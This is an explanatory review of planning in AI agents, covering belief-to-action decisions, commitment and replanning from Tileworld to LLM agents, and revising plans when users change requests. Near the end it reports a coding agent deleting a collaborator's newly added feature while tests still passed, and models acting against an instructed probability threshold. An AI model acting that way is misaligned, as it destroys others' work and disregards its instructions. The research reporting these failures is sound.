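An agent with the right probability still has to choose what to do. Suppose the Astoria costs 140 euros and the assistant could book the last room at another hotel, the Bristol, for 160. If it tries the Astoria first and finds it full, the Bristol's room will have gone and the user will pay 200 euros elsewhere. The expected cost of trying the Astoria is:

`140 × P(free) + 200 × (1 − P(free))`

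At the original probability of 0.8, the expected cost of trying the Astoria is 152 euros, so the assistant should try it. After the site marks the Astoria as full, the probability falls to 0.31 and the expected cost rises to about 182 euros, so the assistant should book the Bristol. The decision changes at a probability of two-thirds.

Sobotka and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the matrix games. They took the belief decoded from the network and worked out which action would earn the most if that belief were true. Playing that action would have raised the open models' expected payoffs in about 95% of games. That percentage includes small gains, because a model that usually but not always picks the better action still loses a little. The conclusion held when the researchers counted only the action each model was most likely to choose. Llama 3.1 70B closed 34% of the gap between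 random and optimal play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed 96% of the rest.

Part of the trouble was a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Listing B first made no difference, so the bias was toward the letter and not its position.

The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a particular belief. In about 70% of trials in the matrix games, this moved the models' play towards what that belief would normally produce, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect was weaker or absent in the other games. So the decoded information influences the models' choices, but only loosely.

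Good choices don't always depend on a belief that a probe can find. In the hardest version of the matrix game, the model had to work out the opponent's type from two possible payoff tables. Probes were least accurate at identifying the type in this version, yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. The researchers suggest that it responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first working out the type.

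The frontier models did better. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't read these models' activations, so they used the beliefs the models stated. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by acting on its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, mostly lost the preference for a letter and stated more accurate beliefs. Their updates still became less coherent as the game went on, though more slowly. The researchers compared actual and possible payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini, so we don't know how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have gained by acting on their stated beliefs.

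*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also suggests that models' stated beliefs and actions are only loosely connected. It gives models a probability threshold for acting and estimates from their choices which threshold they actually apply. Capable models' stated probabilities were good evidence of what they believed, but their actions did not always fit both the stated probability and the instruction. For example, an assistant told to try the Astoria only above a probability of two-thirds might report 0.6 and try it anyway.

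In Akke and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models mostly acted on their beliefs. The beliefs expressed in their reasoning had a correlation of 0.76 with those implied by their choices. However, the models had trouble carrying out their intentions. They mentioned exploring new options in 92% of their reasoning, but kept choosing experiments close to the ones already in the prompt, and a stronger instruction to explore changed nothing. A tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat, and removing past results from the prompt while leaving them available through the tool helped more. A long transcript can therefore limit how much a model explores, even when it intends to explore.

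### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the conditions under which models updated their beliefs.

| Task | Written reasoning | Strength of the evidence | Typical updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinWorld, simple | No | Given exactly | Wrong after a few results |
| ProteinWorld, simple | Yes | Given exactly | Almost exact |
| ProteinWorld, hard | Yes, no code | Given, but needs simulation | Wrong |
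| ProteinWorld, hard | Yes, with code | Given, but needs simulation | Close to ideal |
| Matrix games, open models | No | Given exactly | Good at first, then too small |
| Forecasts, opinions and papers | Yes | Model has to judge | Towards the first opinion |
| Laboratory experiments | Yes | Model has to judge | Too large |

Reasoning and code correct a model's arithmetic, but not its judgement of how much a piece of evidence is worth. ProteinWorld gives the model every likelihood, whereas nobody tells a hotel assistant how often a listing site is wrong or whether two sites share a source. The age of the models matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models that overreacted in the laboratory tasks were among the newest in the table.

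GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason and knew the opponent's possible strategies, yet their updates still grew less coherent. This conflicts with the ProteinWorld results, where much smaller models stayed almost exact. One reason may be that the ProteinWorld runs were shorter, with six experiments at most. The measure may also contribute to the difference. Evidence that doubles the odds should move a belief from 99% to 99.5%, and a model that rounds both to 99% will appear to have ignored it. Such cases become more common as a game goes on and beliefs approach certainty.

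### Connecting the stored belief to the action

If a harness stores `P(free) = 0.31` for the Astoria and only pastes it into the next prompt, the model's choice need not depend on that number, just as it need not follow a pasted plan. A developer who reads the belief base may therefore misunderstand why the assistant acted as it did. The model may also plan as though a likely belief were certain.

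Developers can test the connection by changing only the stored number and checking whether the action changes. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes another test, which works on records of past decisions. If a stated probability sums up everything an agent knows about an outcome, its action should give no further clue to that outcome:

`action ⊥ outcome | stated belief`

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The assistant might give many hotels the same 70% chance of having a room. If the ones it tries to book turn out to have rooms more often than the ones it passes over, it was using information that the 70% left out.

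For choices with known costs, the harness can turn the model's belief into an action. The model estimates the probability, and code tries the Astoria if the estimate is above two-thirds and books the Bristol otherwise. Sobotka and colleagues' results support this division of work, at least for the open models. Those models would have earned more if their stated beliefs had determined their choices. Putting the decoded belief in the prompt and leaving the choice to the model did not consistently raise payoffs.

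Code acts on a bad estimate just as it does on a good one. If the assistant counts two listings from the same source as independent, it will put the chance of a room at the Astoria at 5% instead of 31%. When the Bristol costs 160 euros, the error doesn't change the decision, because both figures are below the two-thirds needed to make the Astoria worth trying. If the Bristol cost 190 euros, the Astoria would be worth trying at any probability above one in six, and the double counting would make the code book the Bristol instead.

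## How long to keep a plan before thinking again

Any new belief could be a reason to change a plan. The hotel assistant could compare all the hotels again after every tool result, or it could settle on the Astoria and ignore the rest until it had booked a room or failed. BDI researchers call an agent *cautious* if it reconsiders at every opportunity and *bold* if it finishes its plan before reconsidering. The best-known experiments comparing the two used a small simulated grid.

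### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built the grid to test the idea that the best rule for when to reason depends on the environment. In their version, a simulated robot pushes tiles into holes while objects appear and disappear around it. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the game by removing the tiles. Their agent scores points by walking around obstacles to reach a hole before it vanishes. They measured its *effectiveness* as the share of the available points that it collected:

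`effectiveness = points scored / points for all the holes that appeared`

The agent plans by choosing a hole and working out a route to it, and the grid keeps changing while it plans. Kinny and Georgeff varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed relative to the agent. They compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, one that replanned after four steps, and a bold one that replanned only at the end of its plan.

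A small calculation shows what caution costs. Suppose a hole is *d* steps away, each plan takes as long as *p* steps, and the agent stands still while it plans. If it replans every *k* steps, it reaches the hole after this much time:

`time = d + p × ⌈d / k⌉`

The brackets mean "rounded up". For a hole 12 steps away, the times are:

| Cost of a plan | Replans every step | Replans every four steps | Plans once |
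|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 step | 24 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 steps | 60 | 24 | 16 |

When making a plan takes as long as four steps, the cautious agent spends 48 of its 60 units of time planning, and the hole may well be gone by the time it arrives. Caution helps when planning takes no time, because the agent can switch to a better hole without being delayed.

In the experiments, bold agents did best when planning was slow, but their lead shrank or vanished as planning got quicker and the world changed faster. When the world changes quickly, a bold agent often walks all the way to a hole that has already disappeared.

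Kinny and Georgeff then made the bold agent replan at once if its target vanished. With this rule, it beat the more cautious agents at every planning time and every speed of world change they tried. The rule moves the agent from roughly blind commitment to roughly single-minded commitment. It also takes little computation, because the agent checks only one fact and does no planning unless that fact changes.

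### Why commitment helped most at middling speeds

The simplified grid gave an agent little to deliberate about. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, using the compatibility filter she had designed with Bratman and Israel. This version brings back the tiles and gives them shapes, and a hole is worth more if the agent fills it with matching tiles. The agent can carry several tiles, but a heavier load burns more fuel, so it must visit a gas station more often. It also has the goal of stockpiling tiles at particular places.

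Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent seldom considered anything new until it had finished its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed. More committed agents tended to score higher, but beyond a certain point more commitment no longer helped. The most committed agent's lead over the least committed was statistically significant at nine of the 11 rates, though Pollack describes it as "not enormous".

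The committed agent's lead grew as the world sped up, peaked, and then shrank, but never became negative. In a slow world, few new options appear, and an agent has time to consider them all. As the world gets faster, the committed agent saves more time by ignoring distractions. In a very fast world, both agents miss most of the available tasks, so each opportunity that the filter blocks is a greater loss.

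In Kinny and Georgeff's experiment, by contrast, a faster world only hurt the bold agent relative to the others. This is probably because their cautious agents replanned on a fixed schedule, so they did not plan more often as the world sped up. Pollack's least committed agent stopped to deliberate at every change, so it had to deliberate more in a faster world. A developer comparing designs should therefore check what triggers deliberation in the cautious version, as well as how often it happens.

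### Deliberating only when it would change something

An agent could also decide case by case whether to reconsider. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, state the ideal. An agent deliberates optimally if it always deliberates when this would change its intentions and never does so when it would not:

`deliberate now  ⇔  deliberating now would change the intentions`

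An agent usually can't know in advance whether reconsidering its plan will be worthwhile, as Bratman and colleagues noted. But a developer can review a record of its decisions afterwards and count how often it deliberated pointlessly and how often it failed to deliberate when it should have.

The standard also does not account for how much a change is worth. Bratman and colleagues' robot Rosie changed its intention after deliberating over the picture tube, so the deliberation was optimal by this definition, even though the change was worth less than the effort of deliberating.

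Parsons and colleagues apply their ideas to Milou, a simulated robot that collects potato crisps from rooms A and B of a food factory and takes them to a laboratory. A navigation program plans Milou's routes and constantly rates the current route's adequacy from 0 to 1. A separate BDI program chooses where to go and reconsiders when this rating falls or when Milou reaches a destination.

Milou heads for room A and finds the main door closed. The adequacy of the route drops to 0, and the navigation program switches to a detour through a cluttered corridor, which it rates at only 0.2. The BDI program detects the low rating, reconsiders, and sends Milou to room B first. When Milou returns, the door is still closed and the rating drops again. The BDI program reconsiders again, finds no alternative, and keeps its intention. This second deliberation was pointless by the definition above, although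 the same kind of drop in the rating had been a useful warning before.

Schut and Wooldridge bring the decision closer to the ideal by treating deliberation as one more action with an expected value. They adapt a model from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, whose basic rule is:

`deliberate if  expected value after deliberating − cost of deliberating  >  value of carrying on`

In their tests, an agent that chose its level of commitment this way as it ran outperformed agents with fixed policies. Like Bratman and colleagues' filter, the estimate of what deliberation would gain has to take little computation.

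A more recent proposal, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, is that an agent should reconsider its plan only when a conflicting option looks valuable enough on some dimension that the agent can assess with little or no effort. For the hotel assistant, this could be price. If a result already on the screen shows a qualifying hotel for 60 euros less than the Astoria, the assistant reconsiders its choice. It would miss a hotel that is better only in ways that take effort to judge, such as whether the user's mother would like it.

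### How often a language model should make a new plan

Language-model agents face the same choice. A ReAct agent that reasons before every action is at the cautious end. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would do better if they planned less often. They used Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, and a puzzle in which the agent looks for a route through a network but sees only nearby nodes.

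The harness asked the open model Llama 3.3 70B for a new plan at fixed intervals. Between plans, the model chose actions with the latest plan in its input. These are the average results in Crafter over 100 runs:

| New plan | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and it lost most of the benefit. The explanation from Tileworld cannot apply here, because both games pause while the model writes. Paglieri and colleagues think that frequent planning makes behaviour unstable, because each new plan can send the agent in a different direction. In the network puzzle, agents that planned at every step went back to the node they had just left more often than any others, though agents that never planned also did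 this a lot.

The best interval varied with the model and the task. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at the network puzzle with no plan or with a single plan near the start, probably because the puzzle was easy for it. Constant planning also lowered Gemini's scores in Crafter, partly because the model mixed up the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for its own reasoning.

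Asking a model to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B to decide when to plan. They first had the 70B model play 1,024 games, planning every two to 12 steps, and trained the smaller model to imitate it. They then trained the smaller model further with reinforcement learning as it played the game itself. For comparison, they also trained versions that never planned.

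| Training | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The freedom to plan made the agent worse when it had no examples to imitate. After both kinds of training, the small model scored slightly higher than the best untrained 70B agent and wrote 85% fewer tokens. That comparison favours the small model because it had practised the game.

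Even the best agent dropped many plans without a clear reason. A model acting as judge classified 20% of the agent's plans as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as replaced for a good reason, such as meeting a monster. The other 39% fit neither category, though some may have needed more than 15 steps.

When the researchers penalized the agent for every token it used for planning, it wrote fewer and shorter plans, and its score hardly changed. They suggest that with enough practice a model no longer needs to write down what it has learned to do. Written plans were still useful because a person could replace the agent's plan with a better one. With this help, the trained agent collected a diamond, which no agent had managed alone.

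### Planning through rooms the agent has not seen

Commitment also depends on how far ahead an agent plans when it lacks information. The hotel assistant could plan only as far as its first search, or plan the whole trip by assuming that a suitable hotel exists and an airport bus stops outside. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, call the first approach *conservative* and the second *aggressive*. A conservative agent uses only facts it has received or observed, so it plans a few steps, observes and plans again. An aggressive agent fills in missing facts with assumptions, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only if the environment rejects an action.

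Their main test has 100 floor plans with nine rooms each. The agent knows which room contains a coin but not how the rooms connect. In some runs, the aggressive agent also received ten statistics about the floor plans, for example that room 2 was directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The table averages the results for DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. These models found the coin in at least 99% of tasks with every design listed.

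| Agent | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Aggressive until it has failed a set number of times, then conservative, with statistics | 1.1 | 2.9 |

With the statistics, the aggressive agents made about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones. Without the statistics, the aggressive agents made only slightly fewer calls and failed far more often. The mixed design in the last row kept most of the reduction in calls and failed less often than the purely aggressive agent.

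The results were similar in a simulated household, where the agents had no statistics but the objects were in realistic places. Two models completed almost all the tasks with either approach. The aggressive versions made about a third fewer calls but had more failed attempts, which suggests that the models' general knowledge of houses served much the same purpose as the statistics.

The conservative agents never received the statistics, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having them from the effect of basing plans on them. An agent could use the statistics only to decide which door to try first, without basing a plan on them. Huang and colleagues leave that design to future work.

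Models also wrote a formal description of the map, from which a conventional planning program computed the route. They often included a connection that was only likely according to the statistics as though they had seen it, and the program then treated it as certain. For example, room 1 is north of room 9 in 84% of the floor plans, and room 2 is east of room 1 in 86%. If these are independent, the route from room 9 to room 2 through room 1 exists in only about 72% of the floor plans.

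Gemini sometimes wrote in a likely connection that it had already found to be missing. With the statistics, the number of its failed moves that contradicted known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per task. The statistics were exactly right because the researchers had calculated them from the test problems. Inaccurate statistics would probably do more harm, but the researchers did not test any.

Failed attempts did no damage here because the simulator rejected the move and left everything unchanged. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning only where mistakes are easy to undo and the agent has reliable background knowledge. The hotel assistant could safely open a page on a guess that it lists airport hotels, but it should not make a non-refundable booking when it is only guessing that the user's flight lands before the last bus.

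### Replanning when a partner does something unexpected

Kinny and Georgeff's best agent replanned when its target vanished, which is easy to detect on a grid. When agents work together, the important change may be in what a partner is doing. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a cooking game in which two players make burritos in the same kitchen and cannot communicate. A language model, mostly GPT-4o, controls one player by choosing a skill, such as chopping meat or washing a plate. Ordinary code then carries out the moves until the skill is finished. If the partner starts washing plates while the model's player is already doing so, one of them is wasting time.

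The agent stores a probability for each skill the partner might be using, and code updates these with Bayes' rule. The code also calculates how likely the partner's recent moves would be if the current best guess were right. It counts the moves as a contradiction if this likelihood is very low:

`contradiction if  P(recent moves | best guess) < 0.04`

The code has to run this test before it updates the probabilities, because afterwards the best guess may already have switched to a skill that explains the moves, and the moves would not look surprising.

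A single odd move may mean nothing, so the agent interrupts its own skill only if four other conditions hold. The best guess must have stayed the same for three updates and have a probability of at least 65%. The agent must also be partway through a skill, and it must not have interrupted itself in the last six steps. These conditions matter because the likelihood is a product over up to ten moves, so it can be small even when nothing unusual has happened. Ten moves with a probability of 70% each give a likelihood of 0.028, which is below the threshold.

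Goel and colleagues compared this trigger with three others. In an open kitchen, with partners who varied in how much they liked plating food and washing up, the results were:

| The agent replans when | Reward | Replans per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts its best guess | 1,533 | 2.0 |
| Ten steps have passed | 1,490 | 43 |
| Another model recommends it | 1,480 | 119 |
| The partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |

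The differences in reward are small compared with the variation between runs, so the four triggers did about equally well. The surprise trigger needed far fewer interruptions. The last column probably overstates the reduction in model calls, because it seems to count only interruptions. The agent also calls the model whenever a skill ends. An episode lasts 2,400 steps and a skill times out after 30, so there are at least 80 calls even if nothing surprising happens.

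The surprise trigger did not always score highest. With partners who differed in their cooking habits, it earned 337, while replanning every ten steps earned 515. In a layout where the players depend on each other for every dish, all the language-model agents scored close to zero. Agents trained on the game by reinforcement learning, without a language model, did better in most settings.

The researchers also separated two uses of the agent's belief about its partner. The harness could show the belief to the model, use it to trigger interruptions, or do both. These are the rewards in the same open kitchen:

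| | Belief not in the prompt | Belief in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 1,080 | 1,190 |
| Interruptions | 1,405 | 1,533 |

Showing the belief to the model raised the reward by a little over 100 points, while letting the belief trigger interruptions raised it by more than 300. But adding interruptions to an agent that already had the belief in its prompt clearly raised the reward in only two of seven settings.

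Behaviour changed more consistently than reward. Goel and colleagues compared their agent with ProAgent, an earlier design that doesn't interrupt a skill when its partner changes course. In open kitchens, both agents identified the partner's skill correctly almost 80% of the time. But at 41% of decision points, ProAgent estimated the partner's skill correctly and still chose or continued an unhelpful skill itself. The agent with the surprise trigger did this at 20% of decision points. As with the probabilities in the previous section, correct beliefs helped little until code used them to make decisions.

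### What carries over from Tileworld

Kinny and Georgeff's agent had perfect knowledge of the current state of the grid and always made correct plans, so a plan could go wrong only if the grid changed after the agent made it. Language-model agents lack both advantages, which affects when they should replan.

If a planner makes no mistakes and nothing has changed, planning again only wastes time. A language model can make mistakes whenever it plans, so planning again can repair a bad plan or replace a good one with a worse one. Aghzal and colleagues' web agents succeeded more often when they could replan once after a failure, whereas Paglieri and colleagues' agents did worse when they replanned at every step. The tasks and models were different, but together the results favour replanning after a failure over replanning on a fixed schedule.

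Boldness therefore has an extra benefit for language models, because it protects a good plan from needless revision, but also an extra risk, because the agent may persist with a plan that was wrong from the start. An agent that reconsiders only when its target vanishes will never discover that it chose the wrong target. The hotel assistant could finish its plan, with the Astoria available throughout, and only then find that it had misread the dates.

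An agent can be wrong even about its own location. When DeepSeek-Flash wrote formal maps for the coin task conservatively, making no assumptions about unseen rooms, it had 1.59 failed attempts per task, 1.52 of them because it had recorded the wrong location for itself. It usually copied its starting room instead of updating it. Replanning more often would not help if the model kept copying the outdated location, but the harness could fix this by filling in the location from the latest observation.

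Noticing a change also takes work outside Tileworld. The hotel assistant can only learn that the Astoria is full by checking the website. Suppose it has ten steps to complete before booking, such as finding the airport bus and checking the cancellation terms, and all of them are useless if the room is taken. The next table compares checking availability after every step with checking only at the end.

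| Chance that the room goes during each step | Average number of checks | Average steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| 17% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 6.8 |

If a check takes as much work as a step, constant checking is worthwhile only when the chance of losing the room exceeds about 17% per step. Below that, the assistant does better checking less often, for example once just before it pays. Kinny and Georgeff's reactive rule beat the others everywhere partly because their agent didn't have to do any work to get this information.

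Planning time can matter more in real use than in the recent experiments. Crafter pauses while the model writes, but in a real hotel market, another guest can book the room while the model reasons for a minute. The original argument for boldness then applies again. A faster model reduces this problem, just as shorter planning times reduced the bold agent's lead on the grid.

A trigger based on surprise works well only if the agent's expectations are accurate. In the kitchen where the players depended on each other, Goel and colleagues' agent identified its partner's skill only 61% of the time. A wrong guess can lead the agent to treat ordinary behaviour as a contradiction or to miss a real change. Requiring 65% confidence reduces false alarms only if the agent's confidence is justified.

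An agent that reconsiders its plan only when something goes wrong can miss new opportunities. Parsons and colleagues point out that Milou's BDI program could not recognise an opportunity such as a shortcut through an open door, because it received only ratings of the current route. Similarly, a hotel assistant that reconsiders only when the Astoria fills up or raises its price would still book the Astoria if the Bristol halved its price.

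## Revising a plan when it breaks or the user changes the request

An agent that reconsiders its plan must also decide what to do with the work it has finished. Starting again wastes results that are still good, but if the agent continues unchanged, it answers a request the user has abandoned. Chowdhury studies the options in between, in which the agent decides whether to keep, patch or discard each finished result.

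### Three messages during one hotel search

In the hotel example, the assistant's two filters have reduced 200 hotels to 60 in the centre, and then to 22 with a rating of 4 or more. The assistant still has to rank these by price and book the cheapest. Chowdhury considers three messages that could arrive at this point.

| Message | Search | Location filter | Rating filter | Ranking (not yet run) |
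|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Also check the reviews" | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep, and add a review check |
| "Never mind the fancy options" | Keep | Keep | Discard | Patch to cover all 60 central hotels |
| "I'd rather be near the airport" | Keep | Discard | Discard | Wait for the new list |

The first message is an *addition*, and every finished result stays valid.

The second is a *retraction*, assuming that "fancy" refers to ratings. The assistant no longer needs the rating filter, and the ranking step needs a different input. Patching the plan saves more work when a step has already run. If the assistant had already ranked the 22 hotels, it could insert the other 38 into that ranking instead of starting a new one.

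The third is a *revision*, which replaces one requirement with another. The rating filter's result is the easiest to get wrong here, because the user still wants a rating of 4 or more, but the filter ran on the list of central hotels.

### From revising beliefs to revising plans

Logicians have long studied the similar problem of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. Suppose the assistant believes that the Astoria has a free room and that hotels with free rooms always accept bookings. The Astoria then refuses a booking. The assistant must give up at least one of the two beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

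In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a set of rules that any reasonable method of revising beliefs should satisfy. Researchers call this approach AGM, after their initials. The general idea is to change beliefs no more than necessary. The agent must accept the new information, and its beliefs must end up consistent unless the new information contradicts itself. The agent may not add anything that doesn't follow from its old beliefs and the new information together. If the new information doesn't contradict its old beliefs, the agent keeps them all.

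Plans make belief revision harder, because intentions depend on beliefs and also produce new ones. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) extends the AGM rules to a database that holds both beliefs and intentions. Its example is Bobby, a household robot that intends to buy food and then cook it. Because it intends to buy food, Bobby believes that it will be able to cook. If it learns that it has too little money, it has to drop the intention to buy food, then the belief that it will be able to cook, and then the intention to cook.

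The agent Bobby may adopt an intention as long as it doesn't believe that the necessary conditions will fail to hold. This lets it plan dinner before it knows whether the guests are coming. But if Bobby intends to buy both food and cleaning equipment, can afford only one, and could buy both only by robbing a bank in between, the rule oddly allows the database to imply that Bobby will rob a bank.

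Chowdhury adapts the AGM rules to finished steps in a plan. The last column gives an example of how the hotel assistant could break each rule after the airport message.

| Rule | What the revised plan must do | How to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Satisfy the new request | Book the Astoria in the centre |
| Inclusion | Reuse only results that are still valid | Reuse the list of 22 central hotels |
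| Vacuity | Leave alone any self-contained group of results that doesn't depend on the change | Repeat the search of the whole city |
| Consistency | Contain no results that contradict each other | Use both the central and the airport list as the set of suitable hotels |
| Minimality | Cost no more than any other plan that satisfies the new request | Repeat the search of the whole city |

Van Zee and colleagues also prove a representation theorem, which exactly describes all the revision methods that obey their rules. Chowdhury doesn't claim such a result and uses the rules mainly to classify mistakes. Minimality makes an agent efficient. Inclusion makes it safe, but an agent can easily satisfy Inclusion alone by discarding everything.

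### Why a step's own requirement is not enough

Chowdhury proves that no deterministic rule can satisfy both Inclusion and Minimality in every case if it decides what to do with each step's result separately, based on which requirement the step applied and whether the user has changed that requirement. A deterministic rule always gives the same answer to the same input.

The proof needs only two plans with two steps each. In both, the user asks for a different location after the second step.

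| | First step | Second step | Results after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Look up the guest ratings of all hotels | Keep hotels rated 4 or more | Both still valid |
| Plan B | Keep hotels in the centre | Keep hotels rated 4 or more | Both out of date |

In both plans, the second step applied the rating requirement, and the user hasn't changed that requirement. The rule uses no other information about the step, so it must return the same answer in both plans. If it returns "keep", the assistant reuses a list of central hotels in plan B, which breaks Inclusion. If it returns "patch" or "discard", the assistant redoes valid work in plan A, which breaks Minimality. There are no other answers, so the rule fails in at least one of the plans.

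The rule lacks the status of the first step's result. Chowdhury proves that a rule can satisfy both conditions if it is also given the true status of each step's direct inputs and an exact solver then finds the way to finish that uses the fewest resources. Direct inputs are enough because their status already reflects everything before them.

The theorem doesn't show that a language model must fail at this, because a developer can give the model the information it needs by putting the whole plan in the prompt. But the model still has to trace the dependencies correctly for every step it judges.

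### Classify the change once and let code do the rest

Chowdhury's remedy is to give the model an easier question. As the agent works, the harness records the provenance of each result, which here means the requirements the step used and the earlier results it read. When a message arrives, the model identifies only what the user added, removed or replaced. Code then works through the finished steps:

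```
changed = requirements the user added, removed or replaced

for each finished step, in the order they ran
    if it used a changed requirement or read a result that was not kept
        patch it if possible, otherwise discard it
    else
        keep it

find the cheapest way to finish the plan
```

A spreadsheet works similarly, recalculating only the cells that depend on an edited one. In the airport example, the model classifies the message as a change of location. The code keeps the search but discards the location filter, which depends on the old location, and the rating filter, which depends on the location filter's output. Chowdhury proves that this method satisfies all five rules if the model classifies the message correctly, the record of dependencies is complete and the solver is exact.

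Chowdhury tested the method on travel tasks from *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), where each tool call has a randomly assigned cost. The test applied additions, retractions and revisions to 120 requests early, midway and late in each task. With the correct classification, every answer was correct and the average cost was 67.95 units, 43% less than the 119.15 units for restarting. Keeping every old result gave the wrong answer in a third of the cases, namely all those in which the user had replaced the preferences.

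The 43% comes from a version in which code already knew what had changed. To compare methods that use a model, Chowdhury measures how much of the possible saving each one achieves:

`savings = (cost of restarting − cost of method) / (cost of restarting − lowest possible cost)`

On a scale where a restart scores 0 and the best possible revision scores 1, GPT-4o scored 0.44 on *CostBench* when it judged each step separately and 0.90 when it classified each paraphrased message once. It misclassified only messages containing the phrase "that's more than I need", which it took for a change of preference. These mistakes made the agent redo valid work but never made it reuse an outdated result.

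The gap was wider on 188 synthetic plans in which several steps could share an input. The numbers in brackets are how many outdated results the agent reused.

| What the model does | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each step separately | 0.28 (30) | 0.00 (0) | 0.04 (1) |
| Judges each step, knowing the status of its inputs | 0.52 (2) | 0.60 (17) | 0.15 (0) |
| Classifies the change once | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) | 1.00 (0) |

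In the middle row, the models had enough information to reach 1.00, so they fell short because they applied it badly. Judging steps separately worked better in a third environment, where the goal was a checklist. There, GPT-4o achieved 98.5% of the possible saving and made one mistake in 150 cases. Items on a checklist probably depend on each other less than the steps of a search do.

These are older models, and the messages did not come from real users. The method also relies on an exact solver to finish the plan, which a model would probably do less well. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence of tools in less than 75% of their hardest tasks, and in about 35% when costs changed partway through.

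The record of dependencies can also be incomplete. Suppose the assistant chose the centre because the user mentioned a theatre there, but the harness didn't record the reason. If the user then picks a theatre elsewhere, the code will keep the old location filter. Chowdhury treats a step with undeclared dependencies as if it depended on everything, which is safe but means redoing more work.

Finally, the method assumes that discarding a result has no lasting consequences. This is true of a list of hotels but not of a reservation. If the assistant has already booked the Astoria when the airport message arrives, the user still has to pay for the room even if the assistant deletes the booking from its records. The revised plan needs a step that cancels the room, and a non-refundable booking can't be fully undone.

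### What happens when agents are interrupted

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, included actions of this kind in a test of 17 coding agents. They saved an agent's state partway through a task and resumed from it twice, once with nothing changed and once after changing the code, the tools, the request or something else the task depended on. Both runs had the same history up to that point, so the unchanged run shows whether the agent could have finished from there.

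Every agent did worse after a change. The best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67% of undisturbed continuations and 25% of changed ones. When the change concerned an effect outside the workspace, 13 of the 17 agents scored zero on the measure that combines both continuations. In one such case, a cancellation arrived after GPT-5.6 Sol had caused the effect. The agent reversed the effect but failed a separate check that it had preserved the rest of the workspace.

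In another case, a collaborator added a feature while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug. The agent removed the feature, but all 39 original tests still passed because they covered only the original task, not the collaborator's feature. An agent also fails the benchmark if it edits the code correctly but doesn't recheck outdated evidence, so the scores understate how often the final code worked.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as web agents on 165 tasks, interrupting them with messages that added to, revised or retracted earlier requests. The new message normally arrived 60% of the way through the task. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. The other models' success rates also levelled off at around ten actions, so an agent that hadn't recovered by then usually didn't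 recover later.

One failure resembles the mistake with the rating filter. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user changed the starting point to a house called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent didn't fully replace the old starting point on the map page, so it reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route.

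These results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from interruptions, because Zou and colleagues compared interrupted agents with agents that never received the new information, and web tasks are hard even when the request stays the same. On *DynaRev*, whose requests also change midway, the best of five models fully completed 43.1% of the tasks. *DynaRev* also tested 30 of the tasks with all the requirements given at the start. When the requirements were revealed gradually instead, 32% of the results were better, 28% were worse and the rest were unchanged.

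*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when it received the final request directly, but 18% when it had to work out the same request from a conversation in which the user replaced and withdrew many requirements. Conversation length explained little of this difference. In a control test, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a long conversation without changes, and 0.47 for an equally long one with changes.

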